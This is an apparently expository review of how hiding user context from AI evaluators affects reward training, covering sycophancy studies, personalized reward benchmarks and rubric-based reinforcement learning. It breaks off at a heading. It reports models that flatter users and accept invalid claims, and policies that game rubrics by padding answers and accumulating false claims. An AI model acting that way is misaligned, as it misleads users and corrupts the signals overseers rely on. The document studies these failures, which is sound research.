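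Another case is less convincing. A delivery driver with no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The response recommends putting the money in a savings account while he decides, then recommends paying off credit cards. Kempermann and colleagues object that the savings account would earn much less than the debt costs him, but the response presents it as a temporary step.

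Users might solve the problem themselves by mentioning the important facts. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. In one version they started with the facts professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and in another with those ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. The models could then adapt their answers, and the judge without a profile could read the added facts in the question.

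Disclosing five facts reduced the gap between the two judgments for highly vulnerable clients in finance from between 1.7 and 1.9 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. In health, the gap was still 1.3 to 1.4 points. Some of the remaining gap in finance may be ordinary inconsistency in the judge's scores, because the gaps appear to count disagreements in either direction and even the least vulnerable clients had a gap of 0.7 to 0.8.

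The exact size of the fall is uncertain for other reasons too. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against a large set of expert ratings, and three profiles per theme and level of vulnerability cannot represent everyone who asks for advice. The judge's instructions may also have produced part of the result. When the judge had a profile, it could score a response one point below what the usual rules suggested if the user was highly vulnerable, and one point above if the user had strong resources. This could account for about half of the fall for the most vulnerable users and all of the rise for the least vulnerable.

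A lower safety score does not by itself change what a policy learns, because a change that affects all responses equally cancels out when they are compared. Hiding the user's profile distorts training when knowing the user would change which response is better.

### How much more accurate are informed evaluators?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which the user's needs decide which response is better. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that lists what each user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 and the second about 1.5 on a five-point scale for meeting the user's criteria.

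The most accurate blind evaluator was also Gemini 3 Flash, which picked the right response 72 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the subject. When the researchers gave it the user's actual criteria, it was right 98 to 99 percent of the time. Blinding lowered its accuracy by 23 to 25 percentage points. This is close to a worst case, because the model had written the better response from the same list of criteria it later used to judge, and a developer would rarely have such a precise account of what a user wants.

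Blind evaluators did better than chance partly because some advice that suits a particular user is also sensible for people in general. An employee who wants help dealing with a supervisor, for example, gets useful advice from any response that recommends an early, honest conversation. The rejected responses were also somewhat less helpful in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones, so a blind evaluator could identify some of the preferred responses without knowing anything about the user.

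*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used preferences from real conversations with a Chinese AI assistant, and profiled each user by age, education, region, life stage, device price, AI use and feedback habits. On 800 pairs of responses, adding this profile raised the best reward model's agreement with the user's preference from 76.9 to 81.9 percent, cutting its errors by about a fifth. The study also sorted the pairs by what made the preferred response better, and tested 18 general-purpose models as judges.

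| Why the user's preferred response was better | Best reward model without profile | Best reward model with profile | Average change across all 19 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognized the user's present state | 86.5% | 86.5% | −0.7 points |
| It inferred an underlying need | 80.5% | 80.5% | −1.9 points |
| It matched the user's preferred style | 62.0% | 76.0% | +10.7 points |
| It respected a long-term preference | 78.5% | 84.5% | +1.7 points |

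Most of the gain concerns style. When the better response depended on what the user needed at that moment, the conversation was usually a better guide than the profile, and some judges became less accurate when they had both. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on underlying needs, for instance, fell from 62.5 to 51 percent.

Ten human annotators averaged 82.7 percent accuracy on the same pairs, although the review protocol withheld the profiles from them. On style they reached 80.7 percent, compared with 62 percent for the blind reward model. They could apparently infer from the conversation much of what the reward model had to get from the profile. An evaluator who reads the conversation more carefully can therefore recover some of the accuracy that blinding seems to remove, as long as the developer has not also redacted the conversation.

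These profiles were also coarse. None of the seven characteristics is as specific as a job contract that ends in March or a history of anorexia, so the five-point gain does not measure the value of knowing a user's detailed circumstances.

Hong and colleagues then examined how blinding affects the score of a personalized response. Seven assistants answered 1,000 prompts, once with the user's profile and once without. An evaluator that could not see the profile preferred the answer written without it in 62.5 percent of comparisons. When the evaluator had the user's true profile, this fell to 54.8 percent. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57 percent of that drop, so the evaluator was mostly responding to the match between answer and user, not just to the presence of a description. A policy trained on the blind evaluator's scores would usually lose reward for personalizing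 its answers.

### When information about the user makes things worse

Even the evaluator with the true profile preferred the unpersonalized answer slightly more often than not. Hong and colleagues found that most assistants shortened their answers when given a profile, and that the assistants that shortened them most lost the most comparisons. GPT-5.5, which did not systematically shorten its answers, was the only assistant whose personalized answers won for every type of user.

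The benefit also varied with the user and the situation. Personalized answers won about 62 percent of comparisons for users who often gave feedback or tended to be critical, but fewer than 40 percent for those who rarely or never gave any. They did about as well as ordinary answers at the start of a conversation, but won only 41 percent of comparisons once there was earlier dialogue. In law, they won 38 percent. A reward model judged the comparisons, not the users themselves, so some of these results may reflect its mistakes. Still, they suggest that a profile is most useful when the right answer depends on the user and the conversation so far contains little information about them.

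Evaluators can also misuse profiles. When Ma and colleagues added ten of the user's earlier posts to the evaluator's prompt, accuracy fell. Existing reward models had been trained to score a response to a question, not to infer what someone's old posts imply about a new one. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the posts into a short list of criteria the user would likely apply. With this list, evaluators regained the lost accuracy and often did better than they had without any profile.

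Training the reward models themselves to use a description of the user gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues tried five methods in three subject areas. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the description improved accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations, by up to 7 points. With a smaller base model, the standard method lost 1 to 3 points in every subject. These figures do not measure the risk that a description of the user will make the policy more sycophantic.

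Extra context also helps safety judges in some cases but not others. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short notes explaining terms that might be unfamiliar in requests they had to classify as safe or unsafe. One set of 194 requests used slang or referred to events after July 2024, which were probably missing from most of the models' training data. On these requests, the notes raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.06. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, many of which depended on local knowledge, the notes made no consistent difference, probably because the judges already understood the terms.

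Alloula and colleagues also shuffled the notes so that they explained terms from other requests, which caused no notable loss of accuracy in either set. Irrelevant notes may be easier to ignore than a user's old posts, which look relevant. The experiment supports giving judges facts they lack, but its notes explained words. A judge that can use a definition may still fail to work out what a person's debts or illness imply. Alloula and colleagues cite earlier work by In and colleagues in which common safety judges missed many dangers to specific users even though they had the users' profiles.

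### Anonymous job applications

Employers have hidden candidates' identities from human evaluators for similar reasons. In France, the public employment service tried removing names from résumés to reduce discrimination against minority candidates. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated the programme with a field experiment. They randomly assigned firms that chose to take part to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. The sample covered 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates in eight départements, according to *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anonymes, en France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials.

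Participating firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when they could not see names, although anonymity was meant to protect those candidates. One explanation Behaghel and colleagues give is that the firms that chose to take part were already relatively favourable to minority candidates, so there was little discrimination for anonymity to prevent.

The other explanation is that anonymity changed how employers read the rest of the résumé. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* explains that sympathetic employers could no longer allow for the poor job prospects that many minority candidates face. A long gap between jobs, for instance, is weaker evidence of a bad worker if other employers keep turning that person away unfairly. Holmstrom's repairer needs the same allowance. Similarly, a rater who doesn't know that a user's contract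 is about to end may mark down a careful financial plan as timid.

The French government abandoned the policy in 2015. Employers who discriminate had little reason to volunteer for the experiment, so it does not show that anonymity would fail among them. For a developer, the effect of hiding a user's background from raters likewise depends on how they would use it. If they would hold it against a response, hiding it can make their scores fairer, but if they would use it to make sensible allowances, hiding it hurts the users who most need those allowances.

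## When should a user's opinion change the score?

Users who contradict a response are sometimes right, and when they are, a response that agrees with them deserves a higher score. A developer who hides every user opinion therefore also withholds some evidence about which answers are correct.

### When an opinion is evidence

Suppose a policy answers a yes-or-no question, and an evaluator who can't check the answer gives it a 60 percent chance of being right. The evaluator then reads that the user disagrees. Let q be how often this user is right about such questions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives

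P(answer is right, given that the user disagrees) = 0.6(1 − q) / (0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q)

The numerator is the chance that the answer is right and the user is mistaken. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the answer is wrong and the user has noticed.

| What the evaluator knows | Chance the answer is right if the user disagrees | Chance it is right if the user agrees | How often the evaluator judges correctly |
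|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion of a user who is right 80% of the time | 27% | 86% | 80% |
| The opinion of a user who is right 55% of the time | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| No opinion | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first user's objection should reverse the evaluator's verdict, but the second user's should hardly affect it. A blinded evaluator stays at 60 percent whichever user objects. This lowers accuracy by 20 points with the first user and not at all with the second. In general, an objection should reverse the verdict only if the user is right more often than the evaluator expects the answer to be right.

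Evaluators seldom know how reliable a user is. Suppose an evaluator's own judgment is right 60 percent of the time, while half of all users are right 80 percent of the time and the other half 55 percent. An evaluator who always sides with the user will be right 67.5 percent of the time, which is better than ignoring users. If only one user in ten belongs to the more reliable group, always siding with the user is right just 57.5 percent of the time, and the evaluator should ignore users' opinions. An evaluator who could tell the two groups apart, and sided only with the more reliable one, would be right 70 percent of the time in the first case and 62 percent in the second.

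Even where siding with users is the evaluator's best strategy, it trains the policy to agree with every user, including those who are right only 55 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's. Two people who believe the same myth add nothing to each other's evidence. The user may also have got the opinion from the model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. A user who applies Bayes' rule correctly but treats the examples as independent evidence becomes more confident without learning anything. An evaluator who trusted that confidence would count the chatbot's agreement as support for the claim.

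### Separating warranted agreement from sycophancy

A model that moves towards a user's view may be flattering the user or learning from them. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate the two by asking language models for probabilities, such as how likely a negotiation was to end in a certain way. The models saw the evidence alone, with a named stranger's opinion, or with the same opinion attributed to the user. The researchers counted as sycophancy only the extra shift caused by attributing the opinion to the user. In GPT-4o mini, the stranger's opinion accounted for about four fifths of the total shift. A small Llama model moved only when the opinion was the user's.

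This method assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger. That is reasonable for a moral puzzle about other people, but not for a question about the user's own job or illness.

Atwell and colleagues also used each model's stated probabilities to calculate the final estimate implied by Bayes' rule. When a model had reacted too little to the evidence, the user's opinion usually moved its estimate closer to that figure. Atwell and colleagues regard this as an accident, since the model moves for the wrong reason. Still, removing the deference without correcting the underreaction would make those estimates worse.

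Another approach is to judge the user's claim itself. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a language-model grader for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. The grader first labels each of the user's claims, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response shows inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid one.

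In one of the study's examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting from several accounts. A good response agrees the anger makes sense but objects to the fake reviews. A sycophantic one sympathizes and says posting factual reviews across platforms is just sharing what happened. An evaluator who hadn't read about the plan would see nothing wrong with that advice.

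To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 responses and discussed the cases where they differed. The grader matched their majority verdict 92 percent of the time. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the researchers didn't, so its absolute rates are probably too high. Comparisons between conditions should be less affected, because much of the error cancels out.

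### What human raters reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first applied the grader to three public sets of human preferences. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. The researchers kept only the conversations in which the user made a claim, about 42,000 in total.

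The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
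| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters lean only modestly towards validation, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of this preference appears on valid claims, where agreement is the right response. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference for validation was +23.4 on invalid moral claims. Its voters judge replies to their own views, which may explain why they reward validation so much more than Community Alignment's annotators do. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having a personal stake.

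By contrast, Chatbot Arena users who invited criticism slightly preferred the less validating response, by 3.5 points, when they made an invalid claim. The way a user states an opinion is therefore some evidence of whether they will vote for a response that corrects them.

The same votes also penalize models for contradicting users who are right. In 6.3 percent of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the rejected response contained inappropriate pushback, while in 2.2 percent only the preferred response did. The figures for inappropriate agreement were much closer, at 8.8 percent for the rejected response and 10.9 percent for the preferred one. A developer who discarded these votes to remove the preference for inappropriate agreement would also lose the penalty for inappropriate pushback.

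Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these preferences. A policy trained on them might learn a cruder rule than the raters followed, such as "agree with the user", because so many of the claims in the data are valid. The grading is also uncertain. Two other language models found an overall gap in the same direction in every dataset, but the three graders agreed only moderately about which individual responses were inappropriate.

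### Rubrics that reward agreement

A developer who distrusts human raters can have a model grade answers against a written rubric instead, but the rubric may also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values that sound harmless, such as empathy, courtesy and mentorship. From about 3,600 values observed in real conversations, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value, following instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong."

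Each value also had an opposing rubric; the one opposing courtesy, for example, rewarded blunt honesty. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps.

They then tested every copy on SycoDrift, a set of about 3,300 messages written to elicit unwarranted agreement. Copies trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.88 percent of the time, compared with 36.93 percent for copies trained on the opposing rubrics. This 2.95-point gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The overall gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still widening when training stopped.

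The effect of an ordinary rubric is probably smaller. Copies trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89 percent, so emphasizing the values added only about 2 points, and the researchers had picked those values because they expected them to cause problems. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing some increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing others, such as realistic expectations, reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric can teach agreement by accident, but not how often this happens or how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

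It also doesn't show whether the opposing rubrics produced better models or just more argumentative ones. SycoDrift contains no claims labelled valid, so a policy that learned to contradict everybody would score very well on it.

### Profiles and past conversations

Many assistants now receive a summary of the user or of earlier conversations along with each question. In the third part of the Meta study, the researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's SycoDrift message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22 to 29 percent. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

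A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. Putting about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) between the profile and the message weakened the effect. With maths, science and coding questions in between, agreement was 2.42 points higher than with no context. Those questions alone lowered agreement by 1.45 points, while personal conversations without a profile raised it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different invented user.

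These invented users are easier to read than real ones, and the researchers wrote each message to exploit something in the user's profile, such as professional pride or political identity. They regard the result as a stress test that probably overstates the effect in ordinary use.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 US students, who each asked a chatbot 90 questions on average over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from Reddit in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

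| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | not significant | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The memory profile was a summary of the same conversations but usually had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalize the answer caused this, so the facts in the profile may not be the main cause. Conversations unrelated to the user also increased sycophancy in three of the models, by 5 to 15 points. This conflicts with the small decrease that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found after technical text. The two studies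 used different models, filler and tests, and neither can explain why the results differ.

Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Context alone made no significant difference, but the match was closer when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, by up to about half a point on a four-point scale. Whether that counts as sycophancy depends on what the student wanted. An explanation that starts from the reader's concerns may be good personalization, but perhaps not if it leaves out the other side.

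The participants were all students, and their conversations came from a single model. A more serious limitation here is that the user was in the wrong in every dilemma. As with SycoDrift, any increase in agreement therefore counts as a failure, even if the same context would have helped a model recognize when a user was right.

Both studies measured models answering users, not judging responses. But developers use the same kinds of model as judges, and a judge that reads a user's profile may also become more likely to side with that user. The wide variation between models suggests that this risk depends heavily on which model the developer picks.

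### Models that stop accepting corrections

Training models to resist pressure has repeatedly made them ignore good advice. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed this early on with trivia questions. They had pairs of models argue about the answers and built training data from the dialogues. One version taught a model only to resist wrong suggestions, and another also taught it to accept right ones.

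| Model | Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the larger model only to resist didn't help it keep correct answers, partly because in some runs it began refusing to answer. Balanced training did better on both measures. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a smaller model with balanced training changed its answer when it assigned the other answer a higher probability than its own, and that the other speaker's confidence made no significant difference. This is close to what Bayes' rule requires, except that the model didn't account for the speaker's reliability.

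Newer tests show similar overcorrection. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user suggesting the right answer but admitting to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on examples of how to resist users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of these corrections, while models trained with rewards for careful reasoning accepted 64.8 to 79.6 percent.

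Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separated two reasons a model might change its answer: a user merely insists that a correct answer is wrong, or a reference note supplies evidence against a wrong one. In the worst case, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist insistence on a fact-checking dataset reduced yielding by 32.9 points but also cut valid updating by about 50. On questions about obscure people and things, however, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and made the model more willing to accept evidence. Training for both goals together helped, but for each of the four models tested, it failed to improve both on at least one dataset.

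Deferring to users and learning from evidence may be partly the same process. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models factual questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. They followed the user about equally often whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would read the answer. The models seem to have given the user's word too much weight as evidence, with little sign that they were trying to please anyone.

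If a model gives one general weight to other people's opinions, reducing that weight may make it less responsive to everyone. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5's rate rose only to 27 percent, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98 percent. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to follow reliable sources, which the instructions hadn't mentioned.

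Shapira and colleagues then edited two small open models. In each, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

Even an objection that contains no information can be useful. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the mistakes that models correct after a user pushes back and the right answers they abandon. The balance between the two depends on how much a model may write before it answers again. If it can reason first, a model can respond to a bare "are you sure?" by checking its work and finding its own error.

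### Too risky to show or too informative to hide?

The argument for hiding users' opinions grows stronger as evaluators improve. An evaluator who is 95 percent sure of an answer should defer only to a user who is right more than 95 percent of the time, and few users are that accurate on settled facts. Human raters don't reliably weigh opinions this way, as Chatbot Arena's votes on invalid moral claims show. The rubric experiment also shows that even a slight tendency to reward agreement can grow as training continues.

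Some opinions, however, convey information the evaluator can't check. A programmer who says a suggested fix is wrong may have just tried it. If the policy then proposes a different fix, an evaluator who hasn't seen the objection may prefer a response that repeats the first one. Blinding the evaluator would then train the policy to resist correction, much as training only to resist persuasion did.

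The evidence so far doesn't settle when a user's opinion should change the score, because each group of studies leaves out the cases that would most support the other side. SycoDrift and the Reddit dilemmas include no users who were plainly right, so they measure the harm of listening to users without the benefit. The overcorrection tests include such users but mostly use questions with known answers, where an evaluator with an answer key could reward a valid correction without seeing the user's opinion. Opinions are most valuable to evaluators who have no key, and none of these experiments trained the same policy with and without access to opinions in that situation.

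A developer could also separate the user's opinion from the reasons for it, removing the programmer's "that's wrong" from the transcript but keeping the error message. Ma, Zou and colleagues provide some support for this approach. When they introduced a reference note with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim, the four models corrected fewer of their mistakes than when it was presented simply as a note. For Qwen3 8B, the average correction rate fell from 53.7 to 40 percent. Evaluators may discount users' evidence in the same way. But if the developer removes every sign of who supplied the evidence, the evaluator can't tell whether it came from someone who is right 80 percent of the time or 55 percent.

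## What do fixed rubrics leave out?

An evaluator with a rubric might see everything that blinding could hide, including the user's whole message and every argument in the response. But this material affects the score only if it bears on a listed criterion, so the developer loses everything else the evaluator noticed.

### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a typical formula. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for a desirable feature and negative for a fault. A language model acts as the evaluator and decides whether each criterion is true of the response. Then

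reward = (weights of desirable features present + weights of faults absent) / total weight

where every weight counts as a positive number, so the reward runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a developer writes the rubric below to grade responses to people who ask whether to repay a 6 percent loan or invest. Response A gives the earlier example's advice to keep several months of living costs in cash and put the rest towards the loan. Response B mentions all the usual considerations, then tells the user to put the whole $10,000 into shares.

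| Criterion | Weight | True of A? | True of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that repaying the loan saves 6 percent for certain | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that share prices can fall | 4 | No | Yes |
| Mentions an emergency fund | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests seeing a financial adviser | 2 | No | Yes |
| Makes a false claim about investment returns | −5 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.70** | **1.00** |

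Response B gets full marks, although someone who follows it and whose contract ends in March could have to sell shares to pay the rent. An evaluator who sees this problem has nowhere in the rubric to record it.

### What a list can miss

The simplest omission is a quality that nobody thought to list. For example, some lenders charge a fee for early repayment, but this rubric gives no points to a response for telling the user to check for one.

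Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, put a limit on the damage. They assume that a response's true quality is itself a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. They then compare the training update that the true reward would produce with the one the rubric produces. The distance between the two is at most

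(sensitivity of the policy) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where the sensitivity measures how strongly the probabilities of responses react to small changes in the policy's parameters. A rubric that misses only minor points therefore cannot push any single update far off course. Small errors can still add up over a long run if they all point the same way.

A weighted sum also ignores interactions between criteria. Suppose a rubric gives credit for "recommends keeping the savings in cash until the job is secure" and for "recommends repaying the whole loan now". Either plan might be defensible, but the user has only $10,000 and can't follow both. If a response is good only when it recommends exactly one plan, and all four combinations of meeting or missing the two criteria are equally common, the rubric score has no correlation with quality, whatever the weights.

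*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that no weighted sum of the criteria can predict better than a constant could. The proof picks a reward specifically to make the given criteria fail, so it doesn't show that real users' preferences are like this. The paper offers the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and doesn't claim it shows that fixed criteria perform poorly in practice.

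A developer could add a criterion for each conflict, but a list of 18 criteria has 153 pairs to check. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) handles one common type of interaction, where a criterion makes sense only if another is met. For instance, a response should earn little for explaining the size of a cash reserve if it never recommends keeping one. The method reduces the credit for the dependent criterion when the other isn't met. It does not cover alternatives or mutually exclusive criteria, such as the two plans above, and it can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

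Fixed rubrics also leave out needs particular to one user. The rubric above gives "mentions an emergency fund" the same credit whether the response suggests one month's costs or six, though one month might be plenty for the tenured professor and far too little for the contract worker. It also gives no credit for respecting the user's dislike of debt, which could reasonably settle a close choice. When Ma, Gao and colleagues gave an evaluator each user's own criteria, its accuracy rose by more than 20 points, a gain that is lost when the same rubric is used for everyone.

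### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much is lost when experts have to express their judgments through a rubric. It used 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for jurors, from a collection written by former lawyers at large US firms. Legal experts had already written and reviewed a separate rubric for each task.

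Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote responses at three quality levels: intermediate, good and excellent. For each level, the researchers told the model how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance to show. They set the levels in advance because using either rubric scores or preferences as the standard would have favoured whichever one they chose.

Fifty-one practising attorneys, with a median of 10 years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. Each attorney alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task.

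| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs placed in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The first row exaggerates how well individual lawyers judged, because the researchers combined everyone's judgments on each task into a single ranking of the three levels before calculating the correlation. Each pair of levels received about 17 judgments per task, and if 17 independent voters are each right 67 percent of the time, their majority is right more than 90 percent of the time. The second row counts individual judgments, where guessing would score 50 percent. By that measure, comparisons do clearly better, by 12.7 points, but neither method is very accurate.

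Combining rubric scores from more lawyers might not help. If a rubric gives the same credit to good and excellent work, averaging only measures that tie more precisely. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Removing the rubrics' penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results. Eight language models doing the same grading also put more pairs in the intended order with comparisons than with rubrics.

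Length complicates the result because the higher-quality response was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs, so an attorney who simply preferred longer documents would have chosen it almost every time. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker response in each pair with a new version longer than the higher-quality one. The higher-quality response's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

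To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it:

- win rate before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- win rate after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Here L is the advantage associated with length and Q is the rest. Solving gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66 percent of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. At equal length, the excellent response would win about 57 percent of the time. This is close to the rubrics' 54.2 percent, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the rubric scores are not adjusted for length.

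Preferring longer responses isn't necessarily a bias, because a legal memo that covers more exceptions is usually longer. Rewriting the weaker responses to a target length may also have changed their quality. The lawyers' open judgments contained something the rubric scores lacked, but the experiment can't show how much was expertise and how much was a liking for long documents, which a policy could exploit.

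Yang and colleagues add that other rubrics might have done better. Theirs were not written to measure the six qualities that separated the levels. Those qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. The prompts may have left stylistic traces that made the levels easier to tell apart at a glance. The study covers only US commercial law, and nobody trained a policy on either kind of judgment.

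### Training against a list

A rubric that ranks a model's responses fairly well before training can still fail once the model starts learning from it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They used a weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the results but had no influence on training.

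Some of the reward came from the evaluator's mistakes. Among criteria that the weak evaluator had just begun to credit, the share that all three panel models rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The most common mistake was to give full credit when a response met only one part of a criterion that required several. With the stronger evaluator, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not grow.

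A better evaluator could not fix gaps in the rubrics. After a model trained on medical questions with the stronger evaluator, judges who used the rubrics preferred its response to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4 percent. They rated the trained model about 1.1 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

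Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the rubrics explains this. They sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by whether a response earns credit for including something or for avoiding a fault.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Credit earned before training | Credit earned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Avoiding a fault | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

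Within the second group, scores for correctness rose slightly, while scores for keeping out unwanted content fell by 6 points. Responses nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Such rubrics are lopsided partly because an author can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't foresee all the ways an answer might mislead. In the savings example, the policy could learn to mention inflation, pensions, tax and diversification whether or not they matter to the user, making the advice about cash hard to find.

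The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Avoiding faults accounts for 22.5 percent of the weight in those rubrics, and the same trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. This fits the explanation, but the two sets differ in their questions as well as their rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance a rubric and train again, so their evidence is correlational. They also ran each training configuration only once.

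The judges who worked without rubrics still had instructions to rate five broad qualities, including conciseness, before giving an overall score, and to watch closely for factual errors. Their preference for the shorter responses may partly reflect those instructions. The model trained with the stronger evaluator had improved on the physicians' rubrics, from 0.21 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The case for rubrics

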